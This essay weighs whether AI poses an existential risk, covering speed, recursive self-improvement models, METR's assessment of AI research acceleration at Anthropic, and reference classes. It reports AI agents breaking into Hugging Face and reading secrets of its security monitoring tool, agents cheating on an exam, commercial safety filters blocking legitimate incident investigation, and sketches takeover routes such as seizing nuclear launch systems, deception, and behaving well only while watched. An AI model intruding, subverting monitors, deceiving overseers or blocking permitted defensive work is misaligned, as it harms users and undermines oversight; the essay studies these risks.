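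In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. They compare AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Cars have to learn on real roads, where mistakes can hurt people, so safety limits how quickly their makers can expand the tests. Electricity also spread slowly. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, it had barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

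This is a strong argument against predictions that AI will transform the whole economy overnight, but a weaker one about harm. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they need it to be reliable and have to change how their staff work, but attackers don't face these constraints. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt them. Destruction can also be much faster than building. In 1666, a fire took four days to destroy most of the old city of London, which had taken centuries to build.

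An existential catastrophe would have to involve the physical world. Killing everyone, or holding power permanently against people who want it back, requires weapons, energy, repairs, and people or machines to do the work. An AI system could order supplies by email and pay people who did not know whom they were working for, but it would still have to wait for the supplies to arrive and the people to finish their work. Anyone who says that speed makes AI an existential risk therefore needs to describe a route to catastrophe with few such delays.

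The most plausible routes to rapid extinction use things that people have already built. Nuclear missiles took decades to develop and deploy but can reach another continent in about half an hour, so a system that gained control of them, or convinced a government that it was under attack, could skip those decades of work. This is a good reason to keep AI well away from launch decisions. But even a large nuclear war might not cause extinction, and the system would still need a way to keep its computers running afterwards.

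Politics is also slow. Elections come every few years, and people usually take time to trust a stranger, however quickly the stranger talks. This slows down any AI system that seeks power by legal means, but it also slows down the laws that might restrain it. Governments can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, many closed schools and borders within weeks because they could see people dying. It is unclear what they would have to see to act as fast against an AI system.

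### Do people need to be fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are much faster than people but think this seldom matters, because few jobs need very quick reactions. For jobs that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole process.

That works well against a reactor, which does not look for ways around the safety system, but less well in a contest, where success depends on being faster than the other side. Grace, who is sceptical about many supposed advantages of AI, suggests that autonomous systems might have a large advantage over people with tools when a strategic situation is changing rapidly. War is the obvious example, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

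Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that if a person has to approve everything an AI system does, much of the benefit of automation disappears. The person then tends to approve things without properly checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic brakes, and they cite the trading halts that followed the flash crash as a success. These measures are sensible, but people have to decide in advance what should trigger the brakes.

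### Fast defenders

Defenders will have fast AI too, so it is misleading to compare tomorrow's AI systems with today's unaided regulators. For example, according to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems with the help of AI, then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. The company removed the intruders and found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it offers to the public.

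For this defence, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It had to run a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. The attackers were not blocked, since OpenAI was running them without the usual safeguards. Defenders can solve this problem by preparing in advance, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) observes that the tools they will need take time to prepare.

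Attackers can also target the defences. OpenAI's agents broke into part of the company's own internal systems too, where they could read passwords and other secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. If both sides are fast, whether the defenders' AI is loyal and hard to corrupt matters more than small differences in its speed. People who rely on that AI have also handed over some of the work of spotting and correcting problems that used to protect them. They may have no better choice, but their safety then depends on the AI being safe.

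### Does speed pass the test?

A difference is relevant only if it is real, disables a check that protects us from existing systems, and is large enough to make an existential catastrophe a serious possibility.

AI systems already do many kinds of mental work far faster than people, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly hundreds of them can adopt one agent's discovery. When harm happens entirely on computers, this speed also keeps people from reacting in time to stop it, unless automatic brakes or other AI systems react for them. These safeguards have worked so far, but only against a simple trading program and agents that were trying to cheat in an exam.

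An argument from speed alone does not pass the third part. Thousands of crashes in share prices have been too fast for people to stop, and none came close to ending civilisation. The known routes to extinction or permanent loss of control include slow physical steps, which give people time to respond if they notice what is happening. Speed does make other dangers worse, above all deception by AI systems, because people who discover it late will have less time to act. But a proponent whose argument relies on deception should give evidence that AI systems would hide harmful plans and that people would fail to find them.

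The argument would be stronger if AI also improved so quickly that defences built for one generation of systems were useless against the next. Whether AI could improve that quickly depends on how fast AI research can go.

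## Whether recursive self-improvement makes AI different

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. Proponents who appeal to recursive self-improvement expect AI to take over the rest of AI research and to speed it up with every generation.

### Good and Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good put the argument forward in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Writing About Our Generation's *An Intelligence Explosion*). He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them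 how to control it.

Since machine design is an intellectual activity, Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy every premise, and at that rate its descendants would take about 700 years to become twice as good.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

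1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allows much more time than today's proponents do. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every line, so a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop building AI would not refute the argument.

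He supports the prediction of human-level AI partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it too. The step to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Raising a child produces human intelligence, but nobody can improve that method enough to produce much more. If engineers reach human level by a method they can keep extending, such as training larger models on more data, they can presumably go further.

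The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system builds a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times better than the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers recognises that diminishing returns could stop the process.

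### A model of growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on those returns. Let A be how capable AI is at AI research, t time, and c a constant:

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and the exponent p measures how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A eventually grows faster than any exponential. If p is less than 1, A still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

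After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice the increase and proceeds at 2^p times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 2^(1−p) months.

| p | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
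| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 40 months |

With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, each takes about 0.71 times as long, so all the doublings, however many there are, happen within about 41 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.707)).

Nothing real becomes infinite, so p would have to fall at some point. Proponents need it to stay high enough for long enough to take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence. They do not need p to exceed 1, because progress could be alarmingly fast even while growth was slowing. If p were 0.9 and the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would produce a thousandfold improvement in 14 months, even though each would take longer than the last.

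The equation also means little unless A is something people can count, such as the number of human researchers whose work the AI could replace. A test score is unsuitable because equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in research ability.

### What goes into p

Suppose that software improvements let a company run more AI researchers, or quicker ones, on the same chips, so that research effort grows in proportion to A. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate experiments. Meanwhile ideas get harder to find, since people tend to find the easy ones first. If each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard, then:

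p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, p is 1.3. If ideas get harder to find at a faster rate, so that β is 1 and λ is still 0.7, p is 0.7.

David Thorstad doubts that improvement could outpace this difficulty. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that proponents rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. Chalmers, for example, observes that a modest difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person made a large difference to what each could design. Thorstad replies that a comparison at one point on the scale is little evidence that such returns would last through many rounds of improvement.

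Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Ideas did get harder to find, but research effort doubled only a little over four times while chip density doubled about 20 times. If the researchers had been machines whose number doubled whenever chip density did, there would have been far more of them than were needed to keep up that pace, and progress would have accelerated. With λ = 1, the figures imply that β is about 0.2 and p about 1.8.

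The same economists' figures for the whole American economy support Thorstad. Research effort there has to grow more than eightfold for each doubling of productivity, which puts p far below 1. So it matters a great deal whether AI research is more like chip design or more like research in the economy as a whole.

Thorstad also argues that capability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a fairly steady pace while their computing power grew exponentially. But this comparison depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a better system could do.

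He is more convincing when he says that physical limits must eventually end any intelligence explosion, but it is hard to know where those limits are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so today's AI is probably far from the limit of efficiency.

### Estimates of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to measure the returns in AI itself, defined as the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is more than one, which is the same condition as λ being greater than β, software progress could keep accelerating even with the AIs doing the research on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later in 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range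 of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns, which includes both progress that slows down and progress that keeps accelerating.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam calculates from current data that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

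These estimates disagree partly because nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory. The data come from periods when people did most of the research and computing power grew enormously every year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

That matters because AIs doing research would need chips for their experiments too. A company that increased its AI workforce a hundredfold without buying more chips would leave each researcher with a hundredth as much computing power to test ideas on. Eth and Davidson discuss this problem, along with the months it can take to train a new model from scratch, and think there may be ways around both. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their analysis suggested that they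 can do so fairly easily. Another, which allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments, suggested that they can hardly do so at all. The data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models.

### Hanson's list of assumptions

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could eventually make the world economy double every few months, but he doubts that one system would far outpace everyone else. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the conditions he thinks that scenario requires. A small company must stumble on one extremely potent innovation and keep its rivals from using it. The resulting system must be far better than people in most important areas, manage enormous internal coordination problems, and be a full agent with its own plans. It must also have almost entirely the wrong goals despite extensive testing, and its owners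 must fail to notice or stop it in time. Hanson adds that in the farming and industrial revolutions large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* mostly replies that a superintelligence could manage all this. For example, it could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordinating itself easy. Hanson answered in the comments that a system becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice the early stages. This seems right. Another commenter gave a better reply, arguing that AI companies had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run, and would probably carry on if a model looked like an improvement.

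Some of Hanson's assumptions are also linked. A system good enough at research to improve itself quickly would probably be good at many other things, and companies now build agents deliberately. It remains doubtful that rivals would be shut out, since even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion soon think China could probably steal the recipe. But this doubt offers little reassurance about AI in general, because several explosions might be no safer than one.

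### Do organisations already improve themselves?

Sebastian Benthall has argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than any individual and try to become more so. A company can hire better people, buy better software, reorganise its departments and spend its profits on more of the same. If that counts as recursive self-improvement, people have lived with it for a long time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the debate replies that a firm cannot rewrite its employees' minds. Arbital observes that these minds supply nearly all of a corporation's intelligence, so it cannot change most of the basic algorithms it runs on or breed better executives. When it tries cruder improvements, it often ends up with more bureaucracy. Few firms have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident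 managers. An AI system could change its own algorithms at a much lower level. Training already adjusts billions of numbers inside a model towards one objective, and a firm has no comparable way to change its workforce.

This is a real difference, but it does not show how large the gains would be. People could have full access to a model's numbers and still not know which changes would make it smarter.

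Human society as a whole is a better precedent than any firm. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which fed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot showed in *Science* that population over two thousand years fitted a curve equivalent to p of about 2. If growth had continued on that curve, the population would have become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade, as people who became richer chose to have fewer children. When the date passed last month, a little over eight billion people were alive.

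A sceptic can reasonably take this as a warning against extending such curves. But the loop broke because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and AI could restore it, since a company with more money can run more copies of a model the same day.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the assessment at length and reports that they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

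METR's main measure was an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR made different assumptions about how hard the questions were, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

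METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration in AI progress that began in late 2025. It guesses that AI is now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, but thinks other causes probably played a large part at first. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive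 for overall progress to double, since progress also depends on computing power. If the same relation held for larger gains, a true twelvefold gain would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

The gap may also exist because AI does not yet do some research work well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its model Claude as able to match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. If people still spend 10% of the original research time on such choices, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold.

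METR's figures could be too high because its index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. They could be too low if automation is still accelerating. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and is not confident in its conclusion.

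Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the support for its claim about training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He may well be right about rivals, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

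Someone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the change. Zvi points out that the released models' scores also fit a single jump with no lasting acceleration, so the evidence for acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR published. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed and that better methods had made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines its arrival as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its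 AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a system would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result if AI provides 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

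They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date in those runs was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026.

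The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company. The model is also a doubtful guide to the next year because its last forecast was wrong, although that forecast was an underestimate. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the danger very seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

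In most of the simple forecasts, progress at the present speed is enough to produce the superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss that date just by arguing that p is below 1. The value of p matters most for what happens afterwards.

### What the speed-up implies about p

In the growth model, A's annual percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1), so after k doublings of A it is 2^(k(p−1)) times as high. If better AI made progress 1.7 times as fast while A doubled three times, and nothing else changed, p would be about 1.26. If A doubled ten times instead, p would be only about 1.08. Nobody has published the number of doublings, and it can't be worked out from METR's index, because the index's points are not units of research ability.

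Other things that affect c probably changed too, since companies hired staff, raised money and learned how to use AI tools. Switching from human to AI labour can also speed up research once without starting a self-reinforcing process. METR compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after, and that comparison alone can't show whether the rate rose once or has begun to accelerate.

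AI progress has accelerated before for reasons other than recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on the measures where the difference was clearest, but it found no acceleration on another measure. This speedup came with a new way of training and using models, and self-improvement isn't needed to explain it.

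Money can also produce a feedback loop, in which AI companies spend revenue on more chips, use them to make better models, and earn more revenue from those models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This loop could be very fast by ordinary standards, but people can interrupt it because it depends on customers, investors and chip factories.

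METR's result is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and moderate evidence that the feedback has so far outpaced diminishing returns. It should make anyone less confident that p is well below 1. To show that p is above 1, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising after AI has taken over nearly all the work, with the number of chips held roughly constant.

### Which checks would fail

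If p is above 1, rivals could stop being a check on each other. Suppose two companies both have p = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, and one follows exactly two months behind the other. At the start, the leader's AI is about 10% more capable. Two months before the end of the leader's 41 months, its AI is four times as capable as the follower's, and a month later it is nine times as capable. With p = 1, the lead would stay at about 12%, and with p below 1 it would shrink. Whether a small lead becomes domination therefore depends on p and on whether the follower steals the leader's work.

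Self-improvement would also leave fewer people in a position to refuse to take part. When Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost a researcher. If AI did the research, a resignation would not reduce the company's capacity to do it, and far fewer people would see enough of the work to warn anybody. Corporations have automated many jobs, but never the work of deciding how the next generation of decision-makers will think.

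However, the speed of improvement is not evidence of what goals the improved systems would have. A company could have p = 1.5 and produce systems that did exactly as they were told. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although it said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Systems extremely good at research would also still face the slow physical steps that limit any attempt to seize power.

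Proponents need a reason to think that the goals would go wrong, and self-improvement offers one. Each generation of AI would help to train the next, so later generations could inherit a mistake and make it worse. If the intended goals had a 99% chance of surviving each step from one generation to the next, they would have only a 61% chance of surviving fifty steps. These figures are invented, and the chance of a mistake might fall as AI systems improved, since the same automation could speed up alignment research.

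That answer depends on alignment research speeding up as much as other AI research, and it may not. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where people can check the result, as they can when a program is supposed to run faster. It is much harder to check whether a system cleverer than its testers has the goals they meant to give it, so AI may speed up capabilities research long before it speeds up safety research.

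## What follows from the lack of precedent

A system far more intelligent than people would be the first of its kind. Many proponents think this alone answers comparisons with corporations and states, which humanity survived but which were never superintelligent. Sceptics reply that every invention was new once, and that people still forecast best by looking at how similar things turned out. This method is hard to apply to superintelligence because it is unclear what counts as similar.

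Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer estimating a 60-year-old man's chance of dying next year can look up what share of 60-year-old men died last year. But he may also smoke, run marathons and live in Glasgow, and each of those groups has a different death rate. With enough records, the insurer can find men who are like him in all these ways. Nobody has records of superintelligences, so people have to use cases that resemble them in one respect and differ in many others.

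### Four sets of past cases

People who argue about AI mostly rely on four reference classes: new technologies, predicted apocalypses, powerful organisations, and species that displaced less capable ones. Freitas-Groff (2023) derived rough probabilities from versions of all four in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

The obvious comparison for a sceptic to make is between AI and earlier new technologies. Two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe observe in Breakthrough Journal that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. No invention has wiped out humanity, but that record does not reduce the chance to zero. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, the estimated chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction, after n harmless ones, is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). With 81 harmless inventions, that is 0.6%. Sorting the same 81 into seven broad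 types and counting each type once raises it to about 6%. Freitas-Groff's own estimates range from 0.61% to 6.33%, a tenfold difference based on the same history.

The figure for predicted apocalypses is much lower, because none has happened. The closest equivalent in Freitas-Groff's collection is a set of threats whose odds someone has tried to estimate, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological attacks. Their average chance of causing extinction within 50 years is about 1 in 19,000.

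Powerful organisations have not caused extinction either, but Freitas-Groff estimates that governments and corporations hold between 5% and 50% of the available resources, depending on the measure. Applied to AI, this precedent suggests that people would survive but have to share control.

The fourth class is the alarming one, because about half of all species of very large land animals died out in the millennia after humans reached them. But humans may be unrepresentative of intelligent species. If the class includes all eight species of great ape, and only humans caused extinctions, the average falls to 6%. If it includes all 450 or so primate species, it falls to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

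| Past cases | What happened | Implied chance of extinction | What AI must be like to belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | No extinctions | 0.6% to 6% for each threatening invention | A tool that people control |
| Predicted apocalypses | None arrived | Close to zero | A danger with no better evidence than earlier ones |
| Powerful organisations | No extinctions, but much control of resources | Close to zero | Subject to the checks that restrain organisations |
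| More capable species | Half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived | 0.1% to 50% | A competitor with goals of its own |

Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines these and a few other classes. He calls the exercise rough and his figures only a starting point.

### Reference class tennis

Arguments over these classes easily turn into the "reference class tennis" that Arbital warns against, with the sceptic citing inventions and the proponent citing mammoths. AI belongs with earlier inventions if it will remain a tool and with invading species if it will pursue goals of its own, so each choice of class assumes an answer to the question the two sides disagree about.

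Scott Alexander derives opposite estimates of the risk from AI using two base rates in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near 0%. About a dozen times, by his count, a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that replaced it, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is shaky, since a species that evolves into another has not exactly been killed by it. Alexander doesn't rely on that count, because his point is that defending a choice of base rate is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

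Freitas-Groff thinks the comparison is still worth making, because some classes are more plausible than others and people can see which ones they would have to rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair defence, but a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to settle much about the size of the risk.

Without a close precedent, people have to ask why past cases turned out as they did. Humans probably helped to wipe out the mammoths because they wanted meat and land and had no use for a living mammoth. They did have a use for chickens, and more than 20 billion are alive today, but those chickens have no say in their future. The history of species therefore suggests that being useful to a more capable species can protect a less capable one from extinction, but not from losing control. For anyone who cites that history, it is more productive to argue about whether AI systems will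 have goals of their own and whether they will need people than about whether AI is more like a steam engine or a hunter.

### Is past safety any comfort?

Proponents argue that because advanced AI is new, past safety with earlier technologies should not reassure anyone. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* mocks the opposite view with a character who thinks a supernova would be manageable. The character reasons that society already has devices that release enormous heat by fusing light elements, namely hydrogen bombs, and has kept them out of terrorists' hands. Arbital calls this mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". Putting bombs and supernovas in the same category does not make the same precautions work for both.

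The logic is right, but the supernova is an unusually easy example because physicists can calculate that it releases more than 10²⁶ times as much energy as the largest bomb ever tested. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, and sceptics doubt that the difference between it and existing systems would be nearly as large. A proponent has to argue for the size of that difference before using the supernova to illustrate it.

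Some sceptics make a purer form of the mistake that Arbital describes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so estimates of the risk from technology should start from zero. But every species has a base rate of zero by this measure until it dies out, as the dodo did in the seventeenth century, so our survival so far doesn't justify starting from zero.

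Humanity lives on every inhabitable continent and has recovered from plagues, famines and world wars, which suggests that an accident would have to be very thorough to kill everyone. This record is much weaker evidence about an opponent that could anticipate how people would respond, because humanity has never faced one cleverer than itself. We would expect people to have survived the steam engine whether or not superintelligence is deadly, so their survival should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger from superintelligence.

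Novelty also removes evidence of danger. If superintelligence is too unlike earlier inventions for their safety to count as evidence, it may also be too unlike Stone Age hunters for the extinction of the mammoths to count. A proponent who has dismissed every precedent is left with no estimate of the risk, let alone a high one.

### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics often rely instead on the record of past predictions that the end was near. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, traces popular fears of technological doom from the end of the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, a toll Landau-Taylor considers comparable to that of the Thirty Years' War. Later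 generations expected radioactive fallout to sterilise the planet, overpopulation to cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and industry to run out of metals or poison everyone.

Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern each time. Thinkers argue, usually correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Then some of them, and many of the activists and journalists who follow, go from saying that this is possible to saying that it will happen soon, without good reason. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years, even though usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

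This history is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios and famous signatories, but it is less useful for estimating the risk from AI. Few of the predictions were about extinction. *On AI Doom*, a blog post that also looks at the record, dates scientifically serious fears of human extinction only from the invention of nuclear weapons, which leaves a short list. Some of the dangers also shrank because people acted on the warnings, which can make those warnings look like false alarms afterwards. Landau-Taylor mentions that rich countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The record also can't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it.

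Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. Alexander goes further and argues that the failed predictions show almost nothing. Critics of AI safety had pointed out that people once feared coffee. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so anyone who wants to draw a lesson has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. He doubts anybody has done this. He admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but this single wrong prediction is no better as evidence than the fear of coffee.

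Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) describes a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fool, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned only that 250 milligrams might be fatal, not that it would be.

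The higher the probability of catastrophe in a warning, the more a safe outcome should count against it. Suppose we give equal odds to two theories, one that each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other that none has any chance. After three harmless generations, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If the first theory had given each generation a 50% chance, it would fall to 11%. Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, so ten safe years would be only slight evidence that he was wrong to worry.

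But the example of the drug assumes that AI has a fatal dose, which sceptics dispute. Every substance is poisonous in a large enough dose, so the doctor knows that a fatal one exists. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, even by 2500, and mentions hacking important systems and helping terrorists. He is right, but those dangers fall far short of extinction, and it is not obvious that AI has a fatal dose in that sense.

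One of Alexander's readers asked how many harmless doses the doctor would have to see before admitting that the drug was safe. Another reader answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 990 days without it, that person should put the odds at about even. This reasoning only works if the forecaster has committed to a period, or at least to a level of AI capability. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates. That may be honest, since he may not know when a catastrophe will happen, but it also means that years without one can never count against his forecast.

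### Only one chance

A second inference from novelty is that humanity will have only one chance to get superintelligence right. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only "before," while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. The methods then have to work the first time "after," when the AI must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the central difficulty of alignment.

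The book's online supplement, which a commenter reproduces under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, illustrates the problem using a colleague called Bob. Suppose you are considering making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could beat him up, and he has no army. The test therefore can't show what Bob would do once nobody could stop him.

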